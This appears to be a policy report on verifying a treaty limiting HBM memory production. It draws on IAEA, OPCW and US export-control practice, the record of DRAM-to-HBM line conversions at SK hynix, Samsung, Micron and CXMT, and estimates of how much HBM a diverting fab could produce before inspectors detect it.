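Re-piping centrifuges involves opening the pipes, which releases uranium gas. The gas reacts with moist air to form hydrogen fluoride, which detectors could pick up. Inspectors would have a comparable chance of catching preparations at a memory fab only if it still lacked the equipment to make high-bandwidth memory.

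### The record in Iraq and Iran

The IAEA's best-known failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. The inspectors checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little power to check whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency began a programme to verify both, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, according to the IAEA's glossary. States that adopt the protocol give inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors under a memory treaty would need similar powers, since TSV tools might be in an undeclared building.

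Inspectors had more success at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, in January 2023. During an unannounced visit, they found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Their samples contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, above the declared maximum of 60%. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations.

These methods work only while inspectors have access. Between the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and 3 September, the IAEA (2025) received no accounts of nuclear material from Iran for any of its safeguarded facilities. The agency inspected the Bushehr power plant in late August but otherwise had almost no access. It warned that the longer this went on, the less able it might be to give assurances about Iran's declared material. An interruption at a memory fab could be worse for inspectors, because HBM made and shipped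 in the meantime would leave nothing in the building to sample. A treaty would need to settle in advance how long an interruption the other members would tolerate.

### Choosing among chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, from Schedule 1, which contains weapons agents and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use, to Schedule 3, which contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make thousands of tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies facing inspection, explains that these sites matter because their equipment is versatile.

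A multipurpose chemical plant makes a batch of one chemical, cleans its vessels and then makes another. How easily it could switch to making a nerve agent depends on whether it has the ingredients, corrosion-resistant vessels and ventilation that protects the workers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors don't have to estimate this for each plant, because a site is open to inspection if it made more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals not on the treaty's lists in the previous year. A memory treaty could likewise cover every DRAM fab above a certain output, including those without TSV tools.

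OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. The rules vary with the type of site.

| Type of site | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country | No limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

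The OPCW approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and €33.2 million for all verification in 2026 (OPCW, 2025). India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) gives 241 as the normal number before the pandemic. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general warned that even 210 inspections might not be feasible because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

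For the unlisted chemicals, software picks the sites at random. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, gives three weighting factors: geographical balance, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member states. No site can receive more than two of these inspections a year. There is also a limit for each country. If it has declared *N* sites of this kind and Schedule 3 sites combined, the most inspections it can receive at them in a year is

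*I* = min(3 + 0.05*N*, 20)

A country with 100 sites would receive at most eight inspections, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20, or one for every 50 sites. Such sparse coverage would be a poor defence against a switch to HBM that took months. Memory inspectors could cover their sites more thoroughly, because five companies make about 99% of the world's DRAM. They could visit every large fab several times a year, choosing the dates by random selection weighted towards equipped and mixed fabs.

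### What chemical inspectors see

A team of two to four inspectors usually begins with a briefing and a tour. They may ask to see production areas, control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, laboratories and warehouses. They also look at first-aid rooms, where the medicines in stock might suggest that staff work with something more toxic than the declared product. Inspectors of memory fabs could look for similar indirect evidence in the spare-parts store and purchases of plating chemicals.

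At sites that handle scheduled chemicals, inspectors compare production, purchases, sales, waste and losses to see whether the quantities add up. At other sites they check only total output, which the owner declares in broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Broad ranges protect commercial secrets and would be acceptable for a fab that declared no HBM, because any HBM would be a violation. In a fab that makes both HBM and ordinary DRAM, a range that wide could hide substantial overproduction of HBM.

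Inspections only occasionally include chemical sampling. Plant staff collect the samples while inspectors watch, and the analysis normally takes place on site. Fab staff could likewise handle wafers while inspectors watch, which would reduce the risk of contamination.

The five days' notice is harder to justify for memory, since an owner could use it to pause the TSV tools and move carriers elsewhere. A case in Syria shows how evidence can disappear during a delay. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to keep them in place, but poor security delayed its visit until late January 2026. The authorities then said that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. They have opened an investigation.

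The convention does allow any member state to request a faster "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice to the country concerned. According to the UK guide, no state has ever requested one. This is probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. Routine unannounced visits, like those to centrifuge halls, avoid this problem and would be more useful in memory fabs.

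Inspectors often find small errors in company declarations and ask for corrections. They record a more serious finding, an "uncertainty", when they cannot make the quantities add up or cannot see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. The UK government describes such findings as very rare. This could mean that companies comply, or that one-day inspections with five days' notice miss violations. Several grades of finding would still be useful for memory fabs, where honest records also contain many mistakes.

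### Managed access

The UK guide describes several methods of managed access, including removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and admitting only some of the inspectors to a sensitive area. It advises companies to use these methods sparingly because routine concealment arouses suspicion. A British company that does not allow enough access can face prosecution.

Random selective access would be especially useful in a cleanroom. Inspectors choose a building, a filing cabinet or a set of documents, and the company opens only that. Suppose a fab has covered 100 machines and five of them are undeclared TSV etchers. If inspectors could choose ten covers to lift, they would have a 42% chance of finding at least one etcher. Four visits with a new choice each time would raise this to 88%, provided the company could not move the machines between the choice and the inspection. Large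 etchers with gas and vacuum connections would be difficult to move that quickly.

An IAEA arrangement could protect the reference layouts that memory inspectors need. Sensitive design information can stay at the plant in a store with two seals, one from the IAEA and one from the state. Inspectors cannot take the information away, and the owner would have to break a seal to alter it between visits.

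Before chemical inspectors leave a British site, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are not taking documents without the company's consent. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime in the UK. The government also approves each inspector beforehand. Under a similar rule, South Korea could reject an inspector with ties to CXMT.

### Reports from equipment exporters

The American scheme is closer to memory production but much weaker as an inspection system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of foreign companies and sites that Americans may not supply without a licence. In December 2024 it created an exception for certain listed fabs that do not make advanced chips. Under *License Exception Restricted Fabrication "Facility" (RFF)*, suppliers can send these fabs some less sensitive equipment without a licence, as long as they do not use it to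 make advanced chips or maintain certain advanced machines.

In the February 2025 version of the rule, the supplier has four reporting duties:

- At least 45 days before shipping, it tells BIS who the buyer is, what the equipment is and what it costs.
- Within 30 days of installing a machine, it reports the date and the buyer's address.
- Every 1 February, it confirms that the fab is not using the machine for advanced chips. This continues while the supplier services the machine and for at least five years after the last service.
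- If it learns that the fab has switched to advanced chips, it informs BIS within one business day.

US export records also identify these shipments by their own code, which the US Census Bureau announced in *New BIS License Type C72*.

The first two duties would be valuable under a memory treaty. With advance notice of a deep-silicon etcher, inspectors would know that a fab was about to gain TSV equipment and could be present when it arrived. They could then check the installation report against the fab's own inventory. But the American rule covers only goods under US jurisdiction. A treaty would need every country with toolmakers to require the same reports, and it would also have to cover second-hand machines.

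The yearly confirmation is much less useful. A switch made on 2 February might not appear in a yearly report for almost twelve months. The supplier has to report sooner if it learns of the switch, but the rule neither requires it to visit the fab nor specifies how it should check. The supplier also has a commercial reason not to scrutinize a customer too closely. Service engineers may know how heavily a fab uses an etcher without knowing which dies go through it.

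No one could truthfully give the confirmation for a fab making current DDR5 anyway, because the US definition of advanced chips also covers DDR5. A treaty that allowed DDR5 would need suppliers or inspectors to confirm something narrower, for example that no die from the fab had more than a set number of vias.

Suppliers send their reports to BIS, and the rule does not require BIS to publish them. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how well the confirmations work or how many involve a site visit. A supplier could overlook a wafer bridge between buildings, like SMIC's, or accept a renamed process, like CXMT's. Someone independent of the supplier would have to detect either by entering the fab, following the wafers and measuring the dies.

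## How long memory makers have taken to switch lines

In all the known switches from ordinary DRAM to HBM, companies acted openly and switched because HBM earned them more money. These switches are an imperfect guide to how long diversion would take. Companies usually announce when a line reaches volume production, but the switch time for a treaty ends earlier, with the first usable stacks. Companies also want low costs and satisfied customers, and a state in a hurry might care less about either. But companies have their equipment suppliers' support, which a treaty violator might lose.

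### Conversions by experienced makers

The smallest documented case is M10F, a plant at SK hynix's Icheon site that used to package ordinary DRAM. According to TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion*, which relays a story from the Korean newspaper ETNews, SK hynix converted the packaging lines to HBM in 2025. The company replaced some machines, changed the materials, obtained a permit from the local fire department and began mass production within about a month of the permit. Its HBM capacity rose from 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month.

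The start date is less certain. Chiang's *SK Hynix converts part of M10 production lines to produce HBM products* reported a conversion at Icheon in July 2024. If this was the same project, it took between 6 and 15 months, depending on when in 2025 production began. M10F presumably received its wafers from SK hynix's existing fabs, so the case shows how fast an experienced company can add packaging but not how fast a DRAM line can start making HBM dies.

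SK hynix is doing something similar on a larger scale in Cheongju. In 2025 it chose an old chip fab there, M8, as an HBM packaging and test site and renamed it P&T6. According to 권 (2026), in *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*, the company began setting up the HBM line in early 2026 and was discussing further orders in mid-November, mainly for bonding, dicing and inspection machines. It wanted some of them by the end of March 2027 and all of them installed by the end of June. The plant would add more than 20,000 wafers a month at full operation. On this schedule, it would take roughly two years to go from choosing the building to installing all the machines, but the most urgent machines would arrive only about two to four months after being ordered.

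Experienced makers have also added TSV capacity quickly. In March 2024, SK hynix planned to double its TSV lines in Cheongju within a year, and Samsung aimed to increase its volume 2.5 times, according to Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "Micron's HBM Production Capacity 20,000 Wafers per Month"*. The same article cites TrendForce's forecast that SK hynix would reach 120,000 to 125,000 wafers a month that year. SK hynix seems to have done so, since its capacity before the M10F conversion was 120,000. Samsung was slower because customers had not yet approved its HBM3E. TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Cut HBM Production Target by 10%* (2024) reports that Samsung lowered its goal for the end of 2025 from 200,000 wafers a month while it waited for that approval.

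A new fab takes longer, mostly because it has to be built first. In 2024, SK hynix announced its investment in M15X, a DRAM fab in Cheongju mainly for HBM. It told investors in October 2025 that it had opened the fab early after two years of construction and was bringing in the first equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025). By April 2026, M15X was increasing its early production, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix M15X reportedly ramps early production*. It therefore took about six months to get from the first tools to early production, although it is unclear whether "early production" means finished wafers or just wafers in progress. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Launches M15 Pilot Line for 1b DRAM Production* (2025) gives an initial target of 10,000 wafers a month.

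None of these cases dates the step that matters most for diversion, in which a working DDR5 line starts printing HBM dies. The switch may be too routine for companies to announce. Other conversions of wafer lines give a rough idea of how long heavier work takes:

- Samsung finished clearing an old flash-memory line in Hwaseong by late July 2026 and was expanding DRAM production there. Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, gives an expected rise of about 15% in general-purpose DRAM capacity by the end of the year, five months later.
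- Micron bought a fab with a finished cleanroom in Tongluo, Taiwan, for about $2 billion. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Cleanroom Race* (2026) reports that this saved more than a year compared with a new building, but mass production would still not begin until 2027.

Both projects involve much more new equipment than a switch from DDR5 to HBM.

### Micron and CXMT

Companies new to HBM have had a harder time, even with good DRAM fabs. In early 2024 Micron was skipping HBM3 to make HBM3E. Many securities firms expected it to have 40,000 wafers a month of HBM capacity by the end of the year, but TrendForce forecast about 20,000. Industry sources told Asia Business Daily that the main reason was Micron's lack of experience with TSVs.

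Micron's 20,000 wafers would have been about 7% of the three leading makers' combined capacity. By the second quarter of 2026, Micron had 18% of HBM revenue. Capacity share and revenue share are different measures, but these figures suggest that a skilled DRAM maker with access to every tool took about two years to become a substantial HBM producer.

CXMT has taken longer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) said that CXMT had not yet built up the tools to convert its standard lines to HBM, but called conversion "inevitable". It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026 and said the company would probably produce HBM3E that year.

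CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but the schedule slipped. Citing ZDNet Korea, Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had placed no orders for mass production and had only enough supplies to make samples. An industry source thought mass production in 2026 was unlikely.

In August, CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. The August output was therefore probably a trial run. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

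*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026. Downing adds that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so it took about two years to reach usable samples and was still not producing it in volume.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They forecast 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. Press reports have also mentioned a CXMT plan for about 60,000 wafers a month of HBM3. But the prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing does not mention HBM, and the company intends to spend the proceeds on upgrading its DRAM lines and on research. This doesn't rule out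 an HBM plan, because CXMT could pay for one in other ways and has good reason not to reveal it to American regulators.

### Tools, skill and export controls

It is hard to tell how much of CXMT's delay comes from a lack of tools, a lack of skill or export controls, partly because the controls can cause the other two.

Tools probably mattered most in 2025, but even then CXMT had several ways to get them. It had a stockpile, and according to Patel and colleagues, it could still buy advanced TSV tools from Japanese suppliers. Export controls covered the newest bonding machines, but older ones could do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, were also building TSV and stacking capacity, so CXMT did not have to install every tool itself. If CXMT had still not placed mass-production orders in 2026, it may have been waiting for a process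 that worked well enough to scale up.

The yields suggest that its main problem is in the wafer fab. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's 8-high HBM3 with a yield of 35% for the DRAM dies and 70% for the later steps:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

If CXMT made the later steps perfect, its overall yield would rise only to 35%. If it instead raised the die yield to 85%, about the level of a mature DRAM process, the overall yield would be about 60%. HBM dies are larger and harder to make than ordinary ones, so 85% may be out of reach, but die production clearly has more room for improvement than the later steps. Wang and colleagues call stacking the "major obstacle", especially for 12-high stacks, but their numbers for 8-high stacks do not support this.

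Wang and colleagues suspect that poor die yield comes from both inferior equipment and inexperience. CXMT has become much better at ordinary DRAM without narrowing the gap in HBM, according to *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026), so controls on general DRAM equipment are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Micron's slow start also shows that inexperience can hold back a company that faces no controls.

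Export controls restrict the equipment CXMT can buy, but they also deprive Chinese chip designers of foreign HBM. Reuters reports that CXMT is going ahead with HBM despite low yields because of this shortage. Patel and colleagues believe that well-designed sanctions could slow the conversion of CXMT's lines "massively", but they are also campaigning for tighter controls, and nobody can observe how fast CXMT would have moved without controls.

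CXMT also had little commercial reason to hurry. In 2026 ordinary DRAM earned it higher margins than HBM and, by Wang and colleagues' estimate, yielded more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's slow progress so far therefore partly reflects its priorities, and it might convert faster if a government that valued AI chips above profit ordered it to.

### The return to DDR5 in 2026

DRAM prices rose so much in 2026 that the established makers also began to reconsider HBM. If they could move lines between HBM and ordinary DRAM within months, inspectors would have to assume that any former HBM line could return to HBM just as quickly.

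The first signs came from Samsung. *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM* (Chee, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was considering moving some HBM3 and HBM3E capacity to products such as DDR5. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* put the amount at around 80,000 wafers a month, which would be more than half of Samsung's forecast HBM capacity for 2024. But the TweakTown article also describes Samsung moving 30% to 40% of its capacity on an older DRAM process, 1a, to the newer 1b and 1c processes. That upgrade requires new equipment, not just new masks. It is unclear how much capacity Samsung actually moved.

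SK hynix followed in June 2026, when the Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that it was postponing the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4 and paying more attention to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) summarises the report and adds that analysts expected operating margins on ordinary DRAM to approach 90% within the year. But a line that stays on HBM3E has not switched to DDR5, so the report is better evidence of where SK hynix was putting its new investment than of what its existing lines could do.

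The most informative account, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026), reports that Samsung and SK Hynix were giving additional or flexible capacity to DDR5 and other conventional memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised customers. The word "flexible" suggests that some lines can make either HBM or conventional memory, but neither company has disclosed how many.

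Contracts explain part of this caution. SK hynix negotiates its HBM sales about a year ahead, and in March 2025 it planned to settle the following year's volume by the end of June, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "HBM Volume for Next Year to be Completed"*. A company that has sold its HBM in advance cannot stop making it when DDR5 prices jump, even if its machines could switch to DDR5 immediately.

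By autumn the companies were planning to expand HBM again. In September, *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that Samsung might pay others to make its DDR5. In October, SK hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply and that its planned shipments would go ahead (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*). Three weeks later the company was discussing the new machines for P&T6.

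The episode is therefore mostly evidence of companies changing their plans for new capacity, and it does not document a line going from HBM to DDR5 and back. But the physical obstacles to such a return are small for a maker that runs both products on the same DRAM process. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Slows 1c DRAM Investment* (2025) describes SK hynix using its 1b process for HBM3E and HBM4. A 1b line could switch to DDR5 by using different masks and skipping the TSV steps. If the TSV tools stayed in place, the line could later return to HBM without waiting for new equipment, however long it had been making DDR5.

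### What the time is spent on

The table gathers the dated cases. "Plan" and "forecast" mark results that companies or analysts expected but had not yet confirmed.

| Case | Starting point | What the company added | Decision | First output | Volume output | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M10F | Ordinary DRAM packaging | Some HBM packaging machines | By July 2024, if the reports match | 2025 | 2025 | 10,000 |
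| SK hynix P&T6 | Old chip fab | HBM packaging and test lines | 2025 | Unclear | First half of 2027 (plan) | Over 20,000 |
| SK hynix M15X | New building | A DRAM fab mainly for HBM | 2024 | About April 2026 | From 2026 (plan) | 10,000 at first |
| Samsung Hwaseong | Old flash-memory line | DRAM equipment | Unclear | Unclear | End of 2026 (forecast) | About 15% more general-purpose DRAM |
| Micron Tongluo | Purchased fab with a cleanroom | DRAM equipment | By February 2026 | 2027 (plan) | Second half of 2027 (forecast) | Over 10% of Micron's capacity |
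| Micron's HBM3E | DRAM maker with little TSV experience | TSV and stacking lines | Before March 2024 | 2024 | End of 2024 (forecast) | 20,000 |
| CXMT's HBM3E | DRAM maker with little HBM experience | TSV and stacking capacity, partly at other companies | 2024 or earlier | August 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | About 5,000 for all HBM at the end of 2025 |
| Samsung's return to ordinary DRAM | HBM3 and HBM3E lines | A newer DRAM process | December 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 80,000 (plan) |

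The time needed to switch to HBM depends on tool delivery and installation, wafer cycle time, yield improvement and customer approval. A state in a hurry could shorten all of these, some much more than others.

**Tool delivery** takes a few months when a regular customer orders familiar machines, judging by P&T6. Urgency can shorten this a little: SK hynix moved the first deliveries to M15X from December to October 2025 after HBM orders surged, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Fast-Tracks M15X Fab Setup as Broadcom’s HBM Orders Surge* (2025). A state could avoid this delay by storing tools before it decided to divert.

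**Installation** is harder to measure. The six months from the first tools to early production at M15X include the time wafers spent in the fab, so connecting and testing the first machines may have taken only about three months. M15X is also an entire DRAM fab, whereas a converted line would need mostly TSV and packaging tools. Night shifts could speed this up, but engineers would still have to tune each machine on test wafers.

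Cycle time is the part of a switch that money shortens least. Memory makers rarely publish it, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of process steps. An HBM wafer goes through about 719 steps before stacking. If each step takes an average of two to four hours, including waiting, the wafer needs 60 to 120 days. Stacking and testing might add one or two months, for a total of three to six months.

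A fab can move a few urgent lots to the front of every queue. If lots normally spend half of their three months in the fab waiting, the urgent ones could finish about six weeks early. This would give a state its first stacks sooner but would not speed up large-volume production, because not every lot can go first.

An owner can also start HBM wafers before the TSV tools are ready, since the wafers only need them late in the process. Let *D* be the delivery time, *I* the installation time, *B* the time from starting a wafer to etching its vias, and *A* the time from that etch to a tested stack. The shortest switch time is then

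*T* = max(*D* + *I*, *B*) + *A*

Suppose a wafer spends three months in the fab, reaches the via etch three quarters of the way through, and then needs six weeks of stacking and testing after it leaves the fab, so *B* and *A* are both 2.25 months. If delivery and installation take three months each, the first stacks are ready after 8.25 months. If the tools are already in storage, *D* is zero and the switch takes 5.25 months. If the tools are already installed and working, it takes 4.5 months. The formula assumes the owner has the masks, base dies and stacking machines ready and that the first wafers work.

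**Yield improvement** takes much longer, but a state can make usable stacks before finishing it. Even an experienced maker can start with low yields, as Samsung did with the DRAM dies for its HBM4, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026). CXMT's HBM3E yield is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. At 25%, a maker needs 2.8 times as many wafers as at 70% to produce the same number of working stacks. That would ruin a business, but a state with a large DRAM fab might accept it.

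If the first stacks fail because of a mistake in the die, the maker has to correct the design, order new masks and wait for another batch of wafers. At four and a half months per attempt, three attempts take more than a year. CXMT has already sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to improve yield. Experienced makers' greatest advantage is probably that they start with a design that works, so they need fewer of these corrections.

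**Customer approval** can take an established maker a year. TrendForce reported that Samsung was still failing quality tests and redesigning its DRAM die after SK hynix had begun mass-producing 12-high HBM3E in September 2024. Samsung reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only around September 2025. A state that controlled both the memory maker and the chip designer could skip most of the approval process. It would still need to test the stacks, since a bad one can spoil an expensive accelerator, but it could accept slower memory. Chinese designers are already considering CXMT's HBM3E even though it performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

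### How far to trust the reports

Much of this record comes from trade articles that repeat one another. The Samsung figure of 80,000 wafers appears in both TweakTown and Han and Kuo's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits*, but it probably has a single origin. Details also change as articles repeat them. OC3D's *SK Hynix to prioritise DDR5 expansion over HBM4 in new production push* presents the June news as a push to make more DDR5, although the Chosun Biz passage it quotes describes a delay in moving HBM3E lines to HBM4.

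Some reports conflict with the companies' own accounts. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Bell, reported that SK hynix was running a pilot line at M15X in September 2025, but SK hynix told investors at the end of October that it had only just started bringing in the first equipment. The company's statement is the better source for the date, and the conflict is a reason to allow for an error of at least a month or two in the other cases.

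Yield figures are even less reliable. In November 2026, DIGITIMES reported that SK hynix led the industry in HBM4 with a yield in the mid-60% range, but Samsung had reportedly reached nearly 80% in August. Both reports could be true if one figure is for finished stacks and the other is for DRAM dies, and reports often don't specify which yield they give.

The companies have their own motives. SK hynix benefits if Nvidia believes that SK hynix might move capacity to DDR5. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) describes the DDR5 boom as leverage for raising HBM4 prices. When reports of an HBM4 delay worried the market, SK hynix told investors that production was on schedule. Digital Today links the market's uncertainty to makers disclosing less about HBM4 than about earlier generations.

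Successful projects are also more likely to reach the press, which could make conversions look easier than they are. For a treaty, the opposite bias may be stronger. Past cases could make conversions look slower than they need to be, because no company has tried to switch as fast as possible regardless of cost. The lower ends of the ranges below are therefore based mainly on the cycle-time estimate, while the upper ends are based more on real cases.

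### Switch times for the three starting points

A mixed fab could have its first extra HBM stacks one production cycle after it starts replacing some DDR5 wafers with HBM wafers. An owner that instead underreported the output of its declared HBM production would have extra stacks sooner.

In an equipped fab, the时间 to switch depends on what its tools were used for before. A former HBM line that still has its old masks needs little more than a production cycle, plus a few weeks to restart the machines. A line for 3DS memory needs an HBM design and probably different stacking equipment, so switching it could take up to a year even if the company makes HBM elsewhere.

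An unequipped fab has the widest range of switching times because the owner's experience matters as much as the tools. SK hynix or Samsung could copy a process from another site. A company without a working HBM process would have to develop one, and CXMT's record suggests this takes years, even for a large DRAM maker with government support.

| Starting point | Estimated time to the first usable stacks | Main condition |
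|---|---|---|
| Mixed fab | 3 to 6 months | Spare TSV and stacking capacity |
| Equipped fab | 4 to 12 months | A working HBM design; the low end is for a former HBM line |
| Unequipped fab, experienced owner with tools in storage | 5 to 9 months | Masks, base dies and stacking capacity ready in advance |
| Unequipped fab, experienced owner who has to order tools | 8 to 18 months | Suppliers willing to deliver and install them |
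| Unequipped fab, owner new to HBM | 2 to 4 years | Access to tools and several rounds of design and testing |

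## How much HBM a switched fab could make before discovery

A 3% accounting error at a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month could conceal about 3,000 wafers a month. If all of them became HBM, they could supply memory for more than 16,000 AI accelerators a month.

### From wafers to accelerators

At the density of SK hynix's HBM3, a 16-gigabit die covers 100 mm². A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but some of the dies at its curved edge are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

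*N* = π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of a die. The first term comes to 707 and the second, the loss at the edge, to 67. The wafer therefore holds about 640 dies, enough for 80 eight-die stacks if everything works.

In practice many dies and stacks fail. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge* (2024) put HBM yields at 50% to 60%. At 55%, a wafer gives 44 working stacks, and 3,000 wafers a month give

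3,000 × 44 = 132,000 stacks

That is enough for 16,500 accelerators, each with eight stacks and 128 gigabytes of memory. Some accelerators also fail during packaging. AI Frontiers assumes that 70% work, and Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chips uses 80% for the company's recent production. At those rates, the owner would end up with 11,550 to 13,200 working accelerators a month. The accelerator counts below do not subtract packaging failures.

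Three thousand wafers a month is small for an established maker. Micron made 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025, according to *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026). But a fab switching 3,000 wafers a month could still make more HBM stacks than CXMT did at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT made 5,000 HBM wafers a month at a 25% yield, which would have produced about 100,000 stacks a month.

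If a treaty set its threshold at 800,000 gigabytes of HBM, enough for 10,000 H100-class accelerators, the diverted fab would reach it 11 days after finishing its first stacks.

### Yield, stack height and generation

The 2024 yield range is now too low for SK hynix (about 70%) and Samsung (nearly 80% for HBM4), and too high for CXMT (20% to 30%). Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*, reports a yield of more than 70% in Samsung's internal tests of HBM4E, the next version after HBM4.

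The table keeps the diversion at 3,000 wafers a month and varies the product. The HBM3E and HBM4 dies each hold 24 gigabits. Their assumed area is 150 mm² in the 25% case, which gives the same density as HBM3, and 120 mm² in the others.

| Product and overall yield | Stacks per wafer | Stacks a month | Accelerators with eight stacks | Memory a month (million gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 8-high, 25% | 20 | 60,000 | 7,500 | 1.0 |
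| HBM3, 8-high, 55% | 44 | 132,000 | 16,500 | 2.1 |
| HBM3, 8-high, 70% | 56 | 168,000 | 21,000 | 2.7 |
| HBM3, 12-high, 55% | 29 | 88,000 | 11,000 | 2.1 |
| HBM3E, 8-high, 25% | 13 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 0.9 |
| HBM3E, 12-high, 70% | 31 | 92,000 | 11,600 | 3.3 |
| HBM4, 12-high, 80% | 35 | 106,000 | 13,200 | 3.8 |

Taller stacks supply fewer accelerators but give each one more memory. The total amount of memory stays the same unless the extra bonds lower the yield. At a 99% yield per bond, going from 8 to 12 layers would reduce output by only about 4%.

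The die area is also uncertain. TrendForce said in 2024 that HBM took up 60% more wafer area than other DRAM, whereas SK hynix's densities imply 85% more. At 60%, a wafer would hold about 745 HBM3 dies, and output would be 16% higher than at 85%. Yield matters more, since the difference in yield between CXMT's HBM3E and Samsung's HBM4 changes the amount of memory from the same number of wafers by a factor of four.

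An owner who diverts a fab to a new product may start near the lower yields and improve. Samsung raised its HBM4 yield to 80% in half a year, faster than the industry expected, according to 강 (2026), *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로*.

### Output over time

Let *W* be the number of wafers diverted each month, *s* the number of working stacks per wafer and *S* the switch time in months. The number of stacks finished by month *T* is

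*Q*(*T*) = *W* × *s* × (*T* − *S*)

once *T* exceeds *S*, and zero before that. The table uses 3,000 wafers and 44 stacks per wafer. It assumes that the owner begins right after one visit and that inspectors discover the diversion at the next. Each range runs from the slowest switch to the fastest, in thousands of stacks.

| Starting point and switch time | Visits every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
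|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed fab, 3–6 months | 0 | 0–396 | 792–1,188 | 2,376–2,772 |
| Equipped fab, 4–12 months | 0 | 0–264 | 0–1,056 | 1,584–2,640 |
| Unequipped fab with tools in storage, 5–9 months | 0 | 0–132 | 396–924 | 1,980–2,508 |
| Unequipped fab that has to order tools, 8–18 months | 0 | 0 | 0–528 | 792–2,112 |
| Unequipped fab, owner new to HBM, 2–4 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If inspectors visited once a year, a mixed fab could finish up to 1.19 million HBM stacks before discovery, enough for about 148,000 accelerators. That is about a tenth of the 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

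Quarterly visits prevent any output in this model, but only if each visit is certain to detect the diversion. If each visit had a 50% chance of detecting it, a mixed fab would finish 396,000 stacks on average before inspectors caught it. An owner who underreported HBM that the fab was already making would need no switch time, and could also hide 396,000 stacks in three months, at 132,000 a month.

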